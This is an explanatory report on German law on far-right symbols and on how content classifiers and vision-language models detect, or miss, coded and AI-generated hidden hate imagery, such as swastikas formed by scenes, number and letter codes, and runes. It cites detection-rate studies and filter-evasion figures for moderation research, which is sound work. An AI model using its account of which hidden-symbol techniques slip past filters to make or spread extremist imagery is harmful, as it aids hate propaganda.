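| Altered or partial signs | "HKN KRZ" | What the original was | Depends on how much of a banned sign remains |
| Antisemitic cartoon figures | The "Happy Merchant" | The history of the caricature, and the caption | Not section 86a, but section 130 if the picture incites hatred |
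| Signs hidden in a scene | A swastika formed by a landscape | How the picture looks from a distance | Yes, if viewers can make out a banned sign |
| Idealised pictures with no sign | A blond family in a meadow | Who posts it, and with what message | No |

The Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Hessen, the state's domestic intelligence agency, explains that number codes usually fall outside section 86a because often only insiders know what they mean. That reason is hard to reconcile with the BGH's ruling on the Gau triangle, in which it made no difference how well the public knew the original. The better reason is still that 88 reproduces no symbol. If obscurity protected the code, it would become illegal once enough people had heard of it, and many people have heard of 88. A number can still be part of a banned emblem, as 18 is in the logo of the neo-Nazi group Combat 18.

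The black sun is a wheel of twelve lightning-shaped runes and can also look like a twelve-armed swastika. It first appeared as a floor ornament in an SS school at the Wewelsburg, a castle in western Germany. The Hesse brochure lists it among the signs that aren't punishable, along with the Odal rune. This is a little too simple for the rune, because courts judge it by its context. The Ministerium des Innern und für Sport Rheinland-Pfalz states the rule more carefully, saying that using a rune is an offence only if an impartial observer would take it for the emblem of a banned organisation. Under public-order law, police in Hesse can stop people from displaying the listed signs even when nobody has committed a crime.

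"HKN KRZ" is "Hakenkreuz", the German word for swastika, without its vowels. It is legal to wear in Germany because the letters aren't themselves an emblem. Consdaple, a clothing label made for the far right, has the Nazi party's German initials, NSDAP, in the middle of its name. Wearing the shirt under an open jacket so that only those letters show can be an offence, and a detector that reads text could find them. But a rule that also caught partial matches would flag customers of Lonsdale, an ordinary English sports brand that has campaigned against racism, because its name shows as "NSDA" under an open jacket.

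The Happy Merchant is a caricature of a greedy Jewish man with a hooked nose. It doesn't represent an organisation, so section 86a doesn't cover it, but it may fall under the parts of section 130 that punish inciting hatred against a group. Pepe the Frog is harder to classify because most pictures of him are harmless. Far-right users adapt the frog by changing his clothes or the caption, and the images they post are often legal.

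Detectors may be particularly weak on figures like the frog. *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful pictures with human-like characters, notes that earlier research focused on people and largely neglected non-human characters. The four older models in the meme study by Chowdhury and colleagues also tended to miss irony, context and other subtle cues, and the meaning of a frog in a particular cap usually depends on such cues.

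### A swastika in a country scene

On 15 October 2023, somebody posted an AI-generated picture on Telegram. At first it looks like an old-fashioned painting of three young blonde women in red and white dresses, standing in a meadow in front of a white wooden house. In a small preview, the details merge into a white swastika on a green background. The scene fits the symbol because it shows the healthy, fair-haired, rural community of far-right fantasy.

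Posting a hidden swastika in public is an offence under section 86a if people can see it, but how visible it has to be is less certain. In the Nix case, the Munich appeal judges disregarded a swastika on a party badge because an ordinary observer couldn't have made it out. A court might also disregard a hidden sign that appears only after someone blurs the picture, but the swastika on Telegram appears in any preview.

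Another picture arranges four Pride flags so that some of their stripes form a swastika, with a caption about Nazis being everywhere. It could be satire, or it could be meant to accuse the LGBTQ community of being fascist. The swastika is obvious either way, and given the Bavarian ruling on the EU dress, claiming irony as a defence would probably fail.

Extremists also hide banned signs without AI by posting photographs of ordinary objects that happen to form a sign from one angle, partly to mock the ban. But a scene like the one on Telegram would take great effort to make without AI. Single pictures can't show how common hidden signs are.

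### How often detectors find hidden signs

*Hate in Plain Sight* tested this with 1,860 generated pictures, combining each of 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or phrases and 39 pictures of symbols) with 30 ordinary scenes. Three members of the research team then looked for the message in each picture. If they saw nothing, they looked again at blurred and shrunken versions.

Annotators judged by majority vote that 1,571 of the 1,860 pictures (84.5%) contained a recognisable message. They noticed it straight away in 1,031 and only in the altered versions of the other 540. The safety checker built into Stable Diffusion, which had generated the pictures, blocked 3.0% of the full set when switched on.

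They then ran the 1,571 pictures through six classifiers and nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The table shows the symbol results for some of these. The last three rows are vision-language models, and their hidden-symbol figures are the better of two results, one from asking a simple question and one from giving step-by-step instructions.

| Checker | Flagged symbols in plain view (39 pictures) | Flagged hidden symbols (967 pictures) | Flagged harmless hidden digits (260 pictures) |
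|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 84.6% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 23.1% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% | 1.8% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Next | 43.6% | 9.0% | 9% |

Q16 was the best classifier at detecting hidden symbols, and LLaVA-Next was the best vision-language model. The models also missed most of the images in which people had noticed the symbol immediately (Q16 flagged only 25.8% of them), so low visibility doesn't explain the failures.

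GPT-4o's perfect score on symbols in plain view is partly circular, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to select the test messages, keeping only those it classified as hateful or sensitive. Its fall to 3.2% is still striking, since it had already recognised these symbols.

Some of the low scores reflect what the products were designed to detect. OpenAI's service, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's checker have no hate category for pictures, so the researchers counted any warning that a picture was unsafe. OpenAI's service flagged one picture out of 39, or 2.6%.

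*Hate in Plain Sight* describes the false-alarm rates on harmless hidden digits as consistently low, but they look less reassuring beside the detection rates. LLaVA-Next flagged 9% of the hidden hate symbols and 9% of the hidden digits, so its record result does not indicate that it recognised anything. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, flagged 10% of the digits and less than 1% of the hate symbols. Even Q16 did only somewhat better than flagging pictures at random. The comparison is rough because the two rates for a vision-language model may come from different prompts.

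The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 1,571 pictures came from one generator and reuse the same 62 messages and 30 scenes. The gap between symbols in plain view and hidden ones is much too large to be explained by this limited variety.

### Why the encoder follows the scene

The vision-language models did hardly better at identifying hidden digits. The best, Gemini 2, named 9.5% of them. Recognising a digit requires no knowledge of extremism, so the models must have had trouble seeing the hidden shape.

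The researchers traced this to the vision encoder, using CLIP as their example. The numbers that CLIP produced for a picture were closer to those for a description of the scene than to those for the hidden message. The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture CLIP connects with a given word. In a scene of a collapsed building, CLIP correctly located the truck and the red bricks but not the misogynist symbol that the whole scene formed.

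A hidden swastika may fill the entire frame, but the encoder's numbers mostly represent the details in front of it. A tiny badge on a collar poses almost the opposite problem, because it disappears when the encoder shrinks the picture.

*Hate in Plain Sight* suggests three causes, which the experiments didn't separate:

- OpenAI collected CLIP's training pictures before 2021, when AI-generated illusions hardly existed.
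- Captions usually describe the most obvious things in a picture. A caption such as "a village in the snow" rewards the encoder for noticing snow and houses, not the shape they form together.
- The encoder produces one fixed list of numbers, whereas a person who suspects something can step back or squint.

### What blurring recovers

Blurring a picture removes the details of the scene, much as squinting does, and contrast correction then strengthens the remaining light and dark areas. With both steps applied, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The models could therefore already recognize the symbols, but missed them because the details of the scene hid them.

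A platform can't simply blur every upload, though. The 70% and 82% figures cover only hateful pictures, so they don't show how many harmless ones would be blocked after blurring. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, measured both missed hate and false alarms on the same collection of pictures. They used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones let through. A checker that flags everything scores 50%. No single fixed filter, such as a blur, scored above about 60%, because the filters that revealed more hidden hate also caused false alarms. Chen and Soydaner paired the filters with a simpler detector than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o might do better.

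Their own method makes seven versions of each picture. These include the original, a heavily blurred version, one that emphasises outlines and several that separate the main shape from the background. It does the same with each sign in a library of known ones. Apart from a scaling factor, the match between picture $x$ and sign $j$ is

$$S_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{7}\alpha_k(x)\,\langle z_x^{(k)},z_j^{(k)}\rangle$$

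where $\langle z_x^{(k)},z_j^{(k)}\rangle$ measures how similar version $k$ of the picture is to version $k$ of the sign. The weights $\alpha_k(x)$ add up to 1, and the program chooses them afresh for each picture. A faint sign might get most of its weight from the blurred version, and a clear one more from the separated shape. Another part of the program then decides whether the picture is harmful.

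This approach reached 93.2% balanced accuracy. It caught about 96% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. Most of the hateful pictures it missed contained faint symbols. Hidden signs must be rare on an ordinary platform, so at a 9% false-alarm rate, false flags would far outnumber correct ones. But the harmless pictures in the test were also illusions, with hidden digits, so ordinary photographs should cause fewer errors.

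The same system still reached 79.5% when trained only on the original pictures, without any changes to CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's numerical representation of an image contains some trace of the hidden sign that ordinary classifiers don't use. The problem therefore looks more fixable than *Hate in Plain Sight* suggests. In that paper, a simple classifier on an unchanged CLIP reached only 62%, though on a somewhat different test.

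### Tests of newer models

*Hate in Plain Sight* tested vision-language models dating from 2023 to early 2025. Chen and Soydaner compared their method with that study's results instead of testing the newest commercial models. No published study seems to have tested the models that large providers run now on these images.

A smaller experiment by Chen and Soydaner suggests that such a test could turn out differently. They gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, 112 illusions that hid ordinary words and objects. It recognised 17.0% from the original pictures, and 98.2% when they asked about all seven versions of each picture and counted an answer as correct if any version produced it. Shrinking the picture alone lowered the small model's score to 2.7%, but earlier researchers had reported near-perfect results from shrinking pictures for a much larger model of the same family. A current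 model that can shrink or filter a picture before it answers might well find most hidden swastikas.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) covers codes that are visible but obscure. It contains 10,709 requests for everyday scenes that look harmless to most people but carry an offensive or political meaning in one part of the world. Its sources for Europe included German catalogues of far-right symbols and codes. A language model rated the harmfulness of each scene from 0 to 10, with or without a briefing on the region's history and society.

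The average rating was 7.74 with the briefing and 6.92 without it. On scenes that are harmful anywhere, the briefing made practically no difference, so it didn't just make the model harsher. Newer models showed the same gap, with the briefing raising GPT-5.5's ratings by 0.58 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.82 on the East Asian scenes.

The differences are fairly small, and even the model without a briefing gave high ratings. But the researchers had told it which kind of harm to rate, whereas a filter in normal use has to identify the kind of harm. The model was also given descriptions instead of pictures, so the results don't show whether it would detect a black sun on a jacket.

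Jang and colleagues also sent a sample of the requests to five image generators with their usual filters, and 96.3% got through. They had chosen requests that look harmless, so this figure doesn't apply to extremist requests in general. Some of the resulting pictures are also not ones a provider should block.

### Runes on Instagram

Coded pictures can stay online for years, as one of the three Instagram posts in the Oversight Board's decision on ambiguous symbols, published on 12 June 2025, shows. The post, a picture of a woman with the words "Slavic Army" and a kolovrat, dated from 2016, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *New Cases Involve Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025). It had been on Instagram for some eight years when Meta removed it, which happened only when Meta referred the case to the Board. The Board took the case in February 2025.

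Meta also left up the post with the iron cross necklace and the rifle T-shirt until it referred the case, although the iron cross had an actual swastika on it. On a necklace, the swastika may have been too small for a classifier to detect. A person who looked closely could have recognised it without knowing any runes.

Meta could in principle remove every Odal rune and kolovrat, but it told the Oversight Board that it worried this would limit discussion of history, linguistics and art. Otherwise, it would have to judge posts like the third one, which combined drawings of a rune and a sword with a quotation about blood and fate from Ernst Jünger, a German writer who served in both world wars. Someone who knows the far right might see this combination as a sign of extremism, but plenty of people read Jünger without being extremists.

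### Why a list of symbols ages

A detector can only match signs that someone has put on its list. The Ministerium des Innern und für Sport Rheinland-Pfalz warns that far-right symbols and the case law on them keep changing, and that the internet has sped this up. Older signs also disappear when the group behind them dissolves. The previous edition of the ministry's publication appeared in 2016, seven years before the current one.

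The current edition went out of date within months. In April 2023 it described the Hammerskins as the last nationwide far-right skinhead organisation in Germany and showed their logo as an example. By March 2024, the brochure from Hesse listed the Hammerskins among the groups banned in 2023 and their logo among the punishable signs, although the logo hadn't changed. If a court lifts a ban, the sign has to come off the list.

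Bans also push people towards substitutes. Because the Nazi war flag is illegal, neo-Nazis march with flags of the German Empire, which are legal. Some on the far right have adopted the Wirmer flag. Josef Wirmer, a member of the resistance, designed it as Germany's new flag if the July 1944 plot to overthrow Hitler succeeded. A detector that treats the Wirmer flag as extremist would misclassify a picture commemorating the people who tried to kill Hitler.

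Ordinary shapes can acquire a hostile meaning too. In *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols*, written for CyberWell, Cohen Montemayor (2025) describes how people use the inverted red triangle to incite violence against Jews and Israelis. The same shape appears on give-way signs. The Nazis also made political prisoners wear it in the concentration camps, so an accurate picture of a camp may well contain one.

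With a library like Chen and Soydaner's, a moderator can add a picture of a new symbol without retraining the whole system. But somebody has to notice the symbol first, and the detector did worse on families of symbols it hadn't been trained on.

A monitor that reads written policies could instead receive an up-to-date guide to codes. In tests by Jang and colleagues, ratings depended on what the briefing covered. For East Asian scenes, the average rating was 7.67 with a briefing on East Asia, 7.45 with no regional knowledge and 7.16 with a briefing on Europe. An outdated guide might do similar harm by directing attention to the wrong signs, though the tests didn't examine that.

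### What happens when the list gets longer

Adding runes and numbers to the list would catch more coded pictures, but most of those signs have far more harmless uses than the Nazi swastika on a flag. The number 88 appears on football shirts and in the usernames of people born in 1988, and many Chinese people consider it lucky. The Hesse brochure mentions the Hagal rune, which the SS put on rings. The Bluetooth logo combines a form of that rune with another rune, so a shape detector could flag a picture of a phone screen.

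Suppose a platform's detector looks only for Nazi swastikas and SS runes. It flags 300 out of a million pictures, and 240 of those are extremist. These counts are invented to illustrate scale. The platform then adds 88, 18 and the Odal rune to the symbols the detector looks for.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures flagged | 300 | 5,400 |
| Extremist pictures among them | 240 | 340 |
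| Harmless pictures among them | 60 | 5,060 |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 6% |
| Review time at 30 seconds a picture | 2.5 hours | 45 hours |

The longer list finds 100 more extremist pictures and flags 5,000 more harmless ones. Blocking all the flagged pictures automatically would mostly punish football fans. If the platform sends them to reviewers instead, the reviewers will spend nearly all their time on football shirts and, as they tire, may start to approve real extremist codes too.

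Requiring two clues would help avoid false matches. The number 88 next to a black sun is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the Instagram post with the iron cross combined a rune with a rifle and a far-right slogan. The rule would still miss anyone who uses one code at a time, but it is probably the better compromise for automatic blocking. Reviewers could use the longer list for accounts that other users have already reported.

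The added signs are usually legal in Germany, so a provider that blocked them would be applying its own rule against extremism. That may be reasonable, but the provider can't justify it by citing section 86a.

### Pictures with no sign

The German far right often uses image generators to make pictures that contain no coded references. For *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, collected 883 posts with AI-generated material from 92 accounts between April 2023 and November 2024. More than 350 of the posts came from channels linked to the AfD. Many pictures showed immigrants as a threat to "native" Germans, whom the generators typically depicted as blond and blue-eyed.

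The analysts found the 883 posts by searching by hand, starting with AfD accounts and aiming for about 200 posts per platform, so the sample can't show how many such posts exist, who posts most or where. It isn't limited to coded pictures and includes 102 music videos. The analysts identified AI material with a detection tool and from faults such as deformed hands and garbled lettering, so they probably missed the most convincing pictures. Only 4% of the posts were labelled as AI-generated.

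More recent monitoring found much the same style. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes a far-right Instagram account with 24,000 followers that promotes "remigration", the mass deportation of ethnic minorities. Its pictures show proud, white, blond people. The men are strong, and the women are often raising children. One picture is captioned "Motherhood – The most important job of all!", which could also appear on a greeting card.

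Other kinds of extremists also use generators this way. An Islamist account in the same monitoring posts videos of heroic figures resisting the German state, and a conspiracist account with over 410,000 followers posts diagrams about chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. The monitoring covers a few example accounts and gives no totals, and its analysts could only presume that AI had made the pictures.

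Section 86a doesn't ban a picture of a blond mother in a cornfield, and neither does section 130 unless the picture or its caption attacks someone. A classifier trained to block such pictures would also block butter advertisements and ordinary photographs of blond families. The caption, the logo and dozens of similar posts on the Instagram account make the political meaning clear, and a platform can consider all of them. An image generator may receive only a request for a mother and two children in a cornfield, which gives it no good reason to refuse.
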